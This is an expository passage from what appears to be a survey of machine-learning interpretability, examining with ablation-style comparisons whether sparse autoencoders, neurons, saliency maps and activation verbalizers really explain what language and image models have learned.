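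Picking the best of many SAE probes by its test score would have favoured the SAEs, because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Kantamneni and colleagues avoided this with a "quiver of arrows" design. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best AUROC on validation data and recorded only that method's score on separate test data. They did this once with SAE probes among the candidates and once without. The difference between the two test scores measures the effect of leaving SAE probes out of a researcher's available methods.

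With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, an SAE probe scored best on the validation data for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test performance. This can happen because a probe that does best on validation data may do worse on test data. Kantamneni and colleagues then varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. SAE probes scored best in validation on up to 40 datasets, but adding them did not meaningfully raise average test performance at any setting.

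The researchers used a different comparison for label noise, because wrongly labelled validation data are a poor basis for choosing a method. They flipped up to half of the training labels and compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression on raw activations. The SAE probe showed no advantage at any noise level. SAE probes also often generalised worse when the test texts differed in kind from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it didn't respond to the French phrase.

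Other probes in the toolkit may do the same job, so the toolkit results alone don't show that SAE probes are poor. But plain logistic regression also scored higher on average than SAE probes in every regime. Some of the shortfall may come from limiting the SAE probes to 128 latents, since scores rose as the probes used more of them. Across eight SAE designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, Kantamneni and colleagues found that newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

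### An advantage that came mostly from pooling

In 2024 Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. They used a single dataset, and their probes drew on every token of a text instead of only the last. They took each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, a step called max-pooling, and did the same with each number in the raw activations. Max-pooling suits latents, most of which are zero most of the time, but it suits raw activations badly because a single number in an activation is unlikely to mean anything on its own.

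Kantamneni and colleagues re-examined this on a random subset of their datasets. SAE probes that read only the last token had beaten the ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets. Max-pooled SAE probes beat last-token ordinary probes on 19.6%, which looks like a success for SAEs. However, the second comparison changes two components at once, the dictionary and the pooling. The researchers therefore gave the ordinary probes a pooling method that suits raw activations:

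score = Σₜ αₜ (xₜ · v), with αₜ = softmax(xₜ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, v is the probe's direction, and q is a second learned vector that sets each token's weight. The softmax makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. When both sides could use either pooled or last-token probes, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%, so more than half of their earlier wins had depended on being compared with a weak substitute.

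Neel Nanda was an author of the probing study, and in 2025 his team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research lower priority. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the decision in *Position* as a response to the negative results on probing and similar ones on steering.

### AxBench

The steering results come from *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how well different methods detect a concept in text and how well they make a model write about it. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. A language model then wrote 144 training examples per concept, half with the concept and half without.

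To test steering, Wu and colleagues gave the model ten everyday instructions per concept, such as a request for travel advice, while steering it towards the concept. A judge model gave each answer three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. Any zero makes the overall score zero, as when a fluent answer ignores the concept. They tried 14 steering strengths, chose the one that scored best on half of the instructions and reported its score on the other half.

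| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
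| Word counts, without activations | 0.914 | – |

Prompting scored five times as high as the SAE, but that comparison removes much more than the dictionary, because prompting doesn't edit the activations directly. Difference in means is closer to a component ablation. It adds a vector to the activations, as the SAE method does, but the vector is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It scored 0.239 against the SAE's 0.165 and won on 59% of concepts, counting ties as half a win. This modest lead required labelled examples, and a linear probe trained on the same examples steered worse than the SAE. The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is therefore true of only some simple baselines.

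The detection column suggests that most of the SAE's shortfall against difference in means came from matching concepts to latents, and little of it from the dictionary. The latent that Neuronpedia's description belonged to had an AUROC of 0.695, while a latent chosen from the same SAE using labelled examples reached 0.917. Measured as gain over guessing, these are 44% and 94% of what difference in means achieved. However, simple word counts did almost as well as the better SAE version, so this detection test is easy for any method that reads activations.

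Using labelled examples to choose the latent did not improve steering. A latent that detects a concept well does not necessarily make the model talk about that concept.

### Better latents or better labels

Two replies to AxBench kept the dictionary and changed how to pick and label latents. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that affect what the model writes next. One latent was active on the word "primary", and turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". Another latent had little to do with hair in the input, but turning it up made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

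Arad and colleagues measure this difference with an output score. They first work out which 20 tokens the latent's direction most favours. They then amplify the latent while the model continues the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how much the highest-ranked of those tokens rises in probability, with an adjustment for its rank. This takes one run of the model per latent and no labelled data. On AxBench's concepts for Gemma-2-9B, they dropped latents with low output scores:

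| Version | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 as Wu and colleagues reported it | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement, which is the difference between the first and fourth rows. Part of that increase came from the rerun without any filter. On layer 31, the rerun accounts for three-quarters of the increase, and the filter improved the score by only about a fifth. On layer 20, the filter accounts for most of the increase. Arad and colleagues suggest that the rerun scored higher because they drew different instructions or because the judge model is unstable. Either cause could have raised the other methods' scores too, but they did not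 rerun those methods. Each concept belongs to one latent, so filtering out latents also removes concepts from the test, while the other methods' scores cover all the concepts.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the labels as well. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on which users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they calculated the share of tokens in a post on which it was active, and looked for the tag that best matched this pattern. Their matching score is

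2TP / (2TP + c · FP + FN)

where TP counts posts that have the tag and activate the latent, FP counts posts that activate it without having the tag, and FN counts tagged posts that don't activate it. The constant c depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on 5% of posts, one false alarm counts as much as about 53 misses, so the score favours latents that are rarely active outside their topic. Jørgensen and Hansen then discarded rare tags and latents with very low output scores, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

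With these pairs, steering on several forums scored about as high as Wu and colleagues had reported for LoRA, but lower than prompting. Removing the output score from the pipeline lowered performance only modestly. The selected latents also steered better than random ones when both kept their old Neuronpedia labels. Both the choice of latents and the new labels therefore seem to have helped.

Jørgensen and Hansen also list tuning the steering strength separately for each latent as a change. They say that AxBench used one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing it for every concept, so this may not have been a real difference. Tuning does matter in general, because latents need different strengths to produce the same effect, as Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) found in *Look Before You Steer*. They also found that the strength needed depends partly on how close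 a latent's direction is to those of other latents.

The comparison with LoRA is also inexact, because Wu and colleagues' LoRA score comes from the old concepts, which were harder. A tag such as "baseball" is simpler than many Neuronpedia descriptions, and prompting also scored better on the new concepts. The results show that AxBench underestimated the directions in the dictionary, but they leave open whether steering needs the dictionary at all. Jørgensen and Hansen did not build difference-in-means vectors from the same tagged posts, which would be the obvious ablation once a researcher has thousands of labelled posts.

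*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (2026)* reports that choosing the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer, and that latents whose directions resemble that of an ordinary probe work about as well. A probe, which doesn't need an SAE, can therefore help to choose which latents to use.

### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons of neurons with dictionary features used the wrong numbers to represent neurons. Researchers had long believed that circuit tracing needed a dictionary because single neurons mixed too many concepts to serve as units.

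Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP, which turns its input into a longer list of numbers, applies a non-linear function, and mixes the results into a shorter list. The neurons' activations are the numbers in the longer list just before the mixing. Earlier studies had compared SAE latents with the shorter list, which is the MLP's output. The non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, so training is more likely to assign a role to each one. Nothing comparable acts on individual numbers in the output, which is also why max-pooling raw activations had been a weak baseline for SAE probes.

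Arora and colleagues tested circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Their measure, m, is the model's raw score for the right verb minus its score for the wrong one. To test a circuit C, they keep its units running and apply mean ablation to all the others. They report two quantities:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

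completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here M is the whole model, ∅ is the model with every unit replaced by its average, and "not C" is the model with only the circuit's units replaced. Suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 with every unit replaced. If m is 4.6 for the circuit alone, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If m is 1.4 for the model without the circuit, completeness is 0.4/4, or 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness scores are better. Both measures are necessary because a model may have two groups of units that do the same job. Either group alone would be faithful, but removing only that group would leave the behaviour intact.

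Arora and colleagues chose the units using pairs of sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "The parents" and "The parent". They first scored each unit with integrated gradients. This standard method estimates how much the unit's change between the two sentences affects m, averaging the effect at several points in between. Circuits of neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs with similar scores, but still somewhat larger than circuits of SAE latents.

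A second change, to the scoring method, closed the remaining gap. RelP, a newer method, replaces the model's non-linear steps with linear ones that match them on the input being studied, and it needs one calculation where integrated gradients used ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons achieved nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, while the circuits of SAE latents from MLP outputs improved only slightly. Whether circuit tracing appeared to need a dictionary therefore depended on the scoring method. Arora and colleagues could see this interaction because they tried both scoring methods with both neurons and latents. If they had used only integrated gradients, they would have credited the SAE with an advantage that a better scoring method removes.

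Using neurons also avoids the reconstruction error of SAEs. A circuit of latents may need an extra, uninterpretable unit for whatever the SAE missed. The main evidence for neurons comes from four simple sentence patterns, with 40 held-out pairs for each. Arora and colleagues found further support in two Gemma models. They also traced how a Llama model names the capital of a given city's state, and found small groups of neurons for steps such as identifying the state. Steering these groups changed the model's answer.

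### Whether people can read neurons

A circuit of 200 neurons is useful as an explanation only if people can tell what the neurons do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argues that they usually can. Much of the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into one neuron came from InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the architecture and weak tools. He reports that when the model's design is improved in ordinary ways, with its size and training data unchanged, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

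In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap reach a similar view of language models by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, for John the Ripper and for the apostle. Its automatic description, based on what activates it, doesn't mention John. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

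That is a narrower claim than one meaning per neuron, since a neuron could contribute different concepts on different occasions. It is also uncertain how few neurons a model uses at a time. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, kept only the most active neurons for each token and set the rest to zero. In one large Qwen model, keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts they tested raised the prediction error by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same increase in 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% but the number per token rose about twentyfold, so someone reading all the active neurons would have far more to read in the larger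 models.

### Concepts nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results on probing and steering are limited in what they show, because in both tasks the researcher names a concept beforehand and then detects it or adds it to the output. Many other methods do this well. But a method such as logistic regression can't list concepts that nobody has named, whereas an SAE provides thousands of candidates. On this view, leaving the SAE out of a probe tests it on a task for which it was never the best tool.

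Their best evidence is itself a component ablation, from work by Movva and colleagues on generating hypotheses. One task was to find which concepts in news headlines predict reader engagement. Movva and colleagues trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, called embeddings, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. When they skipped the SAE and selected numbers directly from the embeddings, the method produced fewer statistically significant hypotheses, and human raters found them less helpful. The SAE version also outperformed topic models and directly prompting a language model.

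This is fairly good evidence that the SAE helped, but the variant without it may again have been weak. There is no obvious reason for individual numbers in an embedding to correspond to concepts, so a language model would struggle to describe them however much information the embedding contained. The comparison with direct prompting does not have this problem.

Peng and colleagues add that a latent can help researchers find hypotheses even if it is too inaccurate to be a good probe. For example, a latent that misses half of the headlines about protests can still suggest that such headlines attract readers. A researcher can then test that hypothesis by labeling which headlines are about protests, without using the latent again.

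Kantamneni and colleagues found some evidence on both sides. One latent was active on ungrammatical sentences in a well-known collection of grammar judgements, including many that the collection labelled as correct. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict disagreed with 25% of the labels. Another latent, which separated human writing from ChatGPT's, responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in that dataset usually ended in a full stop, while the human texts more often ended in a space.

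In both cases, logistic regression on raw activations led the researchers to the same discovery. But they had already made it with SAEs, and a known problem is easier to find. On the mislabelled grammar sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE splits a dataset into many separate features, while an ordinary classifier offers only one.

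Even if discovery needs a list of candidate units, a model's own neurons can provide one without an SAE. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that comparing the neurons of fine-tuned models with those of the original versions helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons they selected also steered models about as well as trained methods did, though they usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Finding hidden behaviours without a learned dictionary weakens the case that SAEs are indispensable for discovery.

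## Withholding the trained model or its activations

The studies of probes and sparse autoencoders above kept the trained network and changed the method. Researchers can also keep the whole method and either randomise the network's weights or withhold its activations. The explanation should then get worse. If it stays the same, it must have come from somewhere else, such as the input or the general knowledge of a language model that writes the explanations.

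### Saliency maps on randomised image classifiers

This kind of test became well known through saliency maps, pictures that highlight the pixels that supposedly drive an image classifier's decision. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class such as "dog" would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers developed methods that produce sharper ones. They often judged these by eye, and a map that outlined the dog looked like a good explanation.

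In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) compared the saliency maps of trained classifiers with maps of the same classifiers after randomising their weights. In one version of the test, they randomised the last layer, then the layer before it, and so on until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the rest as trained. After each step they redrew the map for the same image and measured its similarity to the original. Randomising the last layer alone makes the classifier's answers meaningless, so a map that explains those answers should change as soon as that layer is randomised.

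Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed. Maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed until the randomisation reached the lower layers. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, which uses no trained network, produces pictures much like these maps.

Guided Grad-CAM is a method with two parts, and they behave very differently in this test. The first part, Grad-CAM, uses the network's last convolutional layer, which contains a set of coarse grids, one for each visual pattern the layer detects. Grad-CAM calculates

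map = ReLU(α₁A¹ + α₂A² + … + α_K A^K)

where A^k is the k-th grid and α_k is the average gradient of the class score over that grid's cells. In VGG-16, a standard classifier, each grid has 14 × 14 cells and the image has 224 × 224 pixels, so a cell covers 256 pixels. The map can show roughly where the dog is but not its outline.

The outline comes from the second part, guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation calculates gradients by working backwards from the output, and at each ReLU it sets the gradient to zero wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Guided backpropagation also sets the gradient to zero wherever it is negative, which gives clean lines at full resolution. Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the coarse map to the size of the image and multiplies the two maps pixel by pixel.

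Suppose four neighbouring pixels have guided backpropagation values of 9, 0, 8 and 0, and Grad-CAM gives all four a value of 0.8. Multiplying the two maps gives 7.2, 0, 6.4 and 0. If randomising the upper layers lowers the Grad-CAM value to 0.3 and leaves guided backpropagation unchanged, the product becomes 2.7, 0, 2.4 and 0. The lines become fainter but keep their pattern, and they disappear only where Grad-CAM falls to zero. So guided backpropagation, the part that made the pictures persuasive, depended less on what the network had learned than Grad-CAM did. Grad-CAM alone, the variant with guided backpropagation removed, passes the test.

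Later theoretical work explained why. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that guided backpropagation essentially recovers part of the input image, largely independently of the network's decision. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that a family of methods with modified backpropagation rules ignores the later layers. In several of these methods, each backward step multiplies the signal by a matrix without negative entries. For example, if the matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), the starting signals (1, 0) for "dog" and (0, 1) for "cat" become (13, 8) and (8, 5) after three multiplications. The ratios between the two entries are then 1.63 and 1.60, so it is hard to tell which class each signal came from.

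In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) criticized the test itself, arguing that the choice of task confounds it. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, only the digit's pixels carry any information, so a trained network and a random one may both depend on them. The saliency maps for the two networks could then be similar and both be correct. Using tasks they had designed, Yona and Greenfeld showed that some of the earlier conclusions may have resulted from the tasks used in the earlier work.

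Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) raised two further problems in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Maps of pure noise score very well, because they differ from each other. And when the upper layers are randomized, units with large activations in the layers below still tend to contribute most to the output, so even a perfect explanation should change only partly. They concluded that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. But if a map stays much the same after the layers that choose between classes are randomized, that is still good evidence against the claim that it shows why the network chose one class over another.

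### Sparse autoencoders trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Korznikov and colleagues had randomised parts of the SAE. Heap and colleagues trained every SAE in full and randomised the language model underneath it. They used the Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the versions differ in how they treat these embeddings:

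| Version | Weights | Token embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings included | Random | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own values before training | Pythia's own values before training |
| Control | Trained | New noise every time a token occurs |

The re-randomised weights have the same mean and variance as the trained weights they replace, which keeps activations at a realistic scale. The SAEs used the TopK rule with 32 active latents and had 64 times as many latents as the activations had dimensions. Each SAE was trained on 100 million tokens, and training on a billion tokens for two of the models gave similar results. For each SAE, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 latents and scored the descriptions by fuzzing, the version of automated interpretability scoring that uses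 highlighted tokens.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across the layers, while the control scored close to chance. Explained variance was also often similar for the trained and random versions. The gap was wider in the smallest models, where random versions scored relatively low. This fits a 2023 result from Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that such scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

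Random weights with consistent embeddings gave high scores. The control reversed this ablation by using trained weights without consistent embeddings, and its scores were near chance. The scores therefore seem to depend mostly on whether the same word always enters the network as the same numbers. But the control doesn't isolate this perfectly, since the noise given to the trained model is also unlike anything in its training.

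### Where trained and random networks differ

The random networks' latents were simpler. In an untrained Pythia model, one latent responded to the word "trainers" whether it meant tennis coaches, medical simulators or Asics shoes. A latent from a middle layer of the trained model was described as covering economic concepts and development, and its strongest examples included "Economic Development Authority".

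Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of a latent's activation across tokens:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p_i is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. A latent that responds only to "trainers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to four different words has an entropy of 2. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. In the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise in this way.

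High entropy is a useful sign of abstraction only when the interpretability score is also high, which means that a latent responds to many different words and a short description still predicts which ones. The control had the highest entropy of all, but its latents made no sense. In random networks, latents that responded to more words generally had worse interpretability scores, whereas some of the trained model's latents had both high entropy and high scores.

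This supports other researchers' argument, made soon after the result appeared, that the scoring pipeline explains much of the similarity. A latent that responds to a single word is the easiest to describe, because "active on the word trainers" predicts it almost perfectly. Fuzzing makes the prediction even easier, since the judge sees the word highlighted. A random network that keeps words distinct will produce many such latents, and an average over 100 latents counts each of them as much as a latent for economic development. The scores also failed to reflect other large differences in quality. On one Pythia model, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs with only twice as many latents as dimensions and four active at a time. Their reconstructions were clearly worse, but their interpretability scores were about the same.

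### Structure in the data

A different interpretation is that SAEs pick up structure in the text and not only in the network. Suppose that each token's embedding x is already a sum of a few features from a long list:

x = Dz + noise

Here the columns of D are the features' directions, and z says how strongly each feature is present, with most entries at zero. If a layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

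Wx = (WD)z + W · noise

Multiplying x by W changes the feature directions to the columns of WD but leaves z unchanged, so the same few features are active on each word as before. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore find these features as it could in x, even though W is untrained.

Real layers also apply non-linear functions, so Heap and colleagues tested small random networks with a non-linear function. The SAEs could reconstruct these networks' outputs from few latents even when the inputs were Gaussian noise with no features. A random network may therefore pass on sparse structure from its input or create some itself, and the experiments don't show which effect matters more in the Pythia models.

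In either case, a good score doesn't require the network to have learned anything. That doesn't mean SAEs only describe the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that in language, rare words tend to line up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare or tied to any one piece of input. They recommend that researchers routinely report scores for a random network alongside those for the trained one, but they don't claim that SAEs miss what trained language models learn.

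### Two ways to read activations with a language model

Verbalizers can also produce explanations that do not depend on the target (the model under study), because they are language models with a great deal of knowledge of their own. If a verbalizer describes an activation as being about Paris and adds that Paris is the capital of France, the added fact may come from the target or from the verbalizer.

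Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no training when the target and the verbalizer are copies of the same model. The target processes a text such as "United States", and the researcher saves the last token's activation at one layer. The verbalizer then processes a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The currency of x is". The researcher replaces the verbalizer's activation at the placeholder with the saved one, and the verbalizer completes the sentence. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from Pan and colleagues, first trains the verbalizer on LatentQA, a collection of questions and answers about activations. It also inserts the activations of every token in the text at once.

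In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods reveal anything that the input text does not. They call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting the model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their six tasks ask for facts such as a country's currency or the company that makes a product. An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in the first 20 tokens. As a baseline, they gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

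| Task | Llama: LIT | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: LIT | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food's country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
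| Product's company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star's constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, neither method did better than the plain text, although LIT was significantly better on both athlete tasks with Llama 3. That lead may be partly due to the scoring, because LIT learns in training to answer briefly, while a model that answers at length can reach the 20-token limit before giving its answer. With Ministral, the constellation task accounts for about three-quarters of LIT's deficit.

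Patchscopes scored low even with lenient grading. The researchers inserted each activation into every layer of the verbalizer in turn and counted a question as correct if any of the resulting answers was right. When they used only one source layer and one destination layer, Patchscopes' average score with Llama fell from 0.38 to about 0.1.

### Replacing activations with text

The text-only baseline replaces the activations with the text that produced them. It shows that a high score on these six tasks is not evidence of privileged information, because a model can get the same score without any.

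This result does not show that LIT ignores the activations, because LIT never receives the text and can learn which country or athlete a question is about only from the activations. Without either, it would have to guess. For these tasks, either the text or the activations can supply the needed information, so removing only one is weak evidence of how much it matters when the other is also missing.

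To measure what activations add, a researcher would need to run the test four ways, giving the verbalizer the text, the activations, both or neither. The version with neither would show how well the verbalizer can do by guessing. Comparing the version with both to the version with only the text would show whether the activations contribute anything beyond the text. A variant could supply activations from a different input to test whether the verbalizer uses their content.

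Even a gain from adding activations would not show which model's knowledge the answer reflects. LIT might read "United States" from the activations and supply "dollar" from its own knowledge, or it might read "dollar" directly because the target model had already retrieved it. When LIT and the target are copies of the same model, the two routes nearly always give the same answer. Using models from different families would help to separate them, but when Ministral verbalized Llama's activations, LIT scored only between 0.00 and 0.20 on the six tasks, which left little performance to explain.

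### Recovering the text from the activations

Li and colleagues tested whether the first route, through the text, is feasible. They trained another copy of Llama to reconstruct a text from its layer 15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from a collection of web search results. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary Llama model that had never been trained on activations. This model averaged 0.64, the same as with the original text, while LIT averaged 0.61 when given only layer 15 activations.

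The paper says that the reconstruction always does better under these matched conditions, but its results on the athlete tasks contradict this. LIT scored 0.68 against the reconstruction's 0.58 on positions, and 0.83 against 0.76 on sports. Still, the activations contain enough of the input for a reader to answer most of the questions from the reconstructed text alone.

A single activation contains less information. Reconstructions from the last token's activation averaged about 0.3, below the 0.38 that Patchscopes reached with many attempts but well above the 0.1 it reached with one.

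The experiment shows that a verbalizer could work by recovering the input, but not that it does. The reconstruction could in principle have contained some of the target's knowledge, for instance in an added word that the target associates with the text. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the reconstruction model to reproduce the text exactly.

### When the target and the verbalizer know different things

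A stronger test gives the target model knowledge that the verbalizer lacks. Li and colleagues invented people with six attributes each, such as a country of origin and a favourite food, and trained the target on biographies and interviews about them. This dataset, PersonaQA, has three versions. In the first, each person's attributes fit stereotypes associated with their name. The second shuffles the same attributes among the people, and the third uses made-up names and attributes.

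With the stereotyped people, LIT named the right country 72% of the time, while the text-only baseline got 36% from the names alone. With the shuffled people, LIT's accuracy on country fell to 3%, and it stayed below 10% on every attribute. The verbalizer's answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes more often than the ones the target had learned, because it was guessing from the names. Without the shuffled test, the 72% would have looked like a success at extracting the target's knowledge.

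Both methods scored zero on the made-up attributes, but this may be because a verbalizer can't produce an invented word it has never seen, even if it can read the activation. The result also doesn't establish a limit on verbalizers in general, since activation oracles, which train on a wider range of questions, can recover some facts that a target model learned in training.

The researchers next trained the verbalizer on the made-up people too, with at most ten possible values for each attribute. They also ran the reverse test, in which the verbalizer had been trained on these people and the target had not. The reverse test comes closest to withholding only the target's knowledge.

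| Attribute | LIT: both know | LIT: only verbalizer knows | Patchscopes: both know | Patchscopes: only verbalizer knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Food | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Drink | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Music | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Sport | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Game | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

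Using a target that had never learned the facts did not lower either average. Li and colleagues argue that a faithful verbalizer should have scored zero on this target. That is slightly too strict, since guessing among ten values would be right about 10% of the time, and Patchscopes again had several attempts. But LIT's 45% on favourite foods is hard to explain as guessing. The activations apparently conveyed the person's name, and the verbalizer supplied the facts itself. Someone using such a tool to find out what a model has learned would have wrongly concluded that the target had learned these facts.

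The test provides less evidence about whether verbalizers neglect knowledge the target does have. A linear probe trained on the target's activations averaged only 0.25, so the attributes may have been hard for any method to read. If an activation contains little of the target's knowledge, removing that knowledge can't make much difference. All these experiments used models with about 8 billion weights, and larger verbalizers may behave differently.

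### Benchmarks that require internal information

Li and colleagues suggest building benchmarks from questions that the target and the verbalizer answer differently. If the verbalizer switches to the target's answer when it receives the target's activations, it is probably reading them. Researchers could create such questions by training the target on new facts, or by choosing a target and a verbalizer whose training data end at different dates.

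Newer benchmarks, such as WorkspaceBench (2026), contain questions about intermediate values that a model computes while processing its input. WorkspaceBench has 3,356 questions in 27 families, on topics including safety and logical reasoning. In *the logit lens zoo*, a guide to lenses, mischief (2026) describes it as a benchmark for "global workspace lenses". A lens turns activations into something people can partly read, usually a list of likely words. The term "global workspace" comes from research on the brain. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains that some neuroscientists and philosophers distinguish the small part of brain activity that a person can describe, control and use for deliberate reasoning from the much larger part that runs automatically.

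A tool doesn't necessarily need the target's activations to find an intermediate value that is missing from the input. For example, the value 12 doesn't appear in the question "What is 3 × 4 + 5?", but anyone who reads the question can work it out. A verbalizer could do the same after recovering the text, so these benchmarks still need a text-only baseline. The target's mistakes are the most informative cases. If the target answers 19 because it calculated 3 × 4 as 14, a tool that reads its activations should report 14, while one that solves the problem itself would report 12.

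Another 2026 evaluation tested whether verbalizers can reveal the steps a target model takes when it solves a maths problem without writing anything down. Verbalizers from openly available natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words and then rebuild it from the description, may have done so in some cases, but not reliably.

*Prediction, Explanation, or Over-interpretation?* tests verbalization on two kinds of tasks. One asks the method to describe what the model currently represents about its input, such as whether it recognises that it is being evaluated. The other asks for a property of a story before the model writes it. Story properties are harder to infer from the input text, because an open-ended prompt allows many different stories. However, a baseline could still sample several stories from the same model and predict the most common outcome. A verbalizer would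 have to beat that baseline to show that it had read the model's plans. On the task of detecting whether the model recognises an evaluation, the failures included an activation-based method that answered from the wrong source of activations.

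## Changing the starting text of natural language autoencoders

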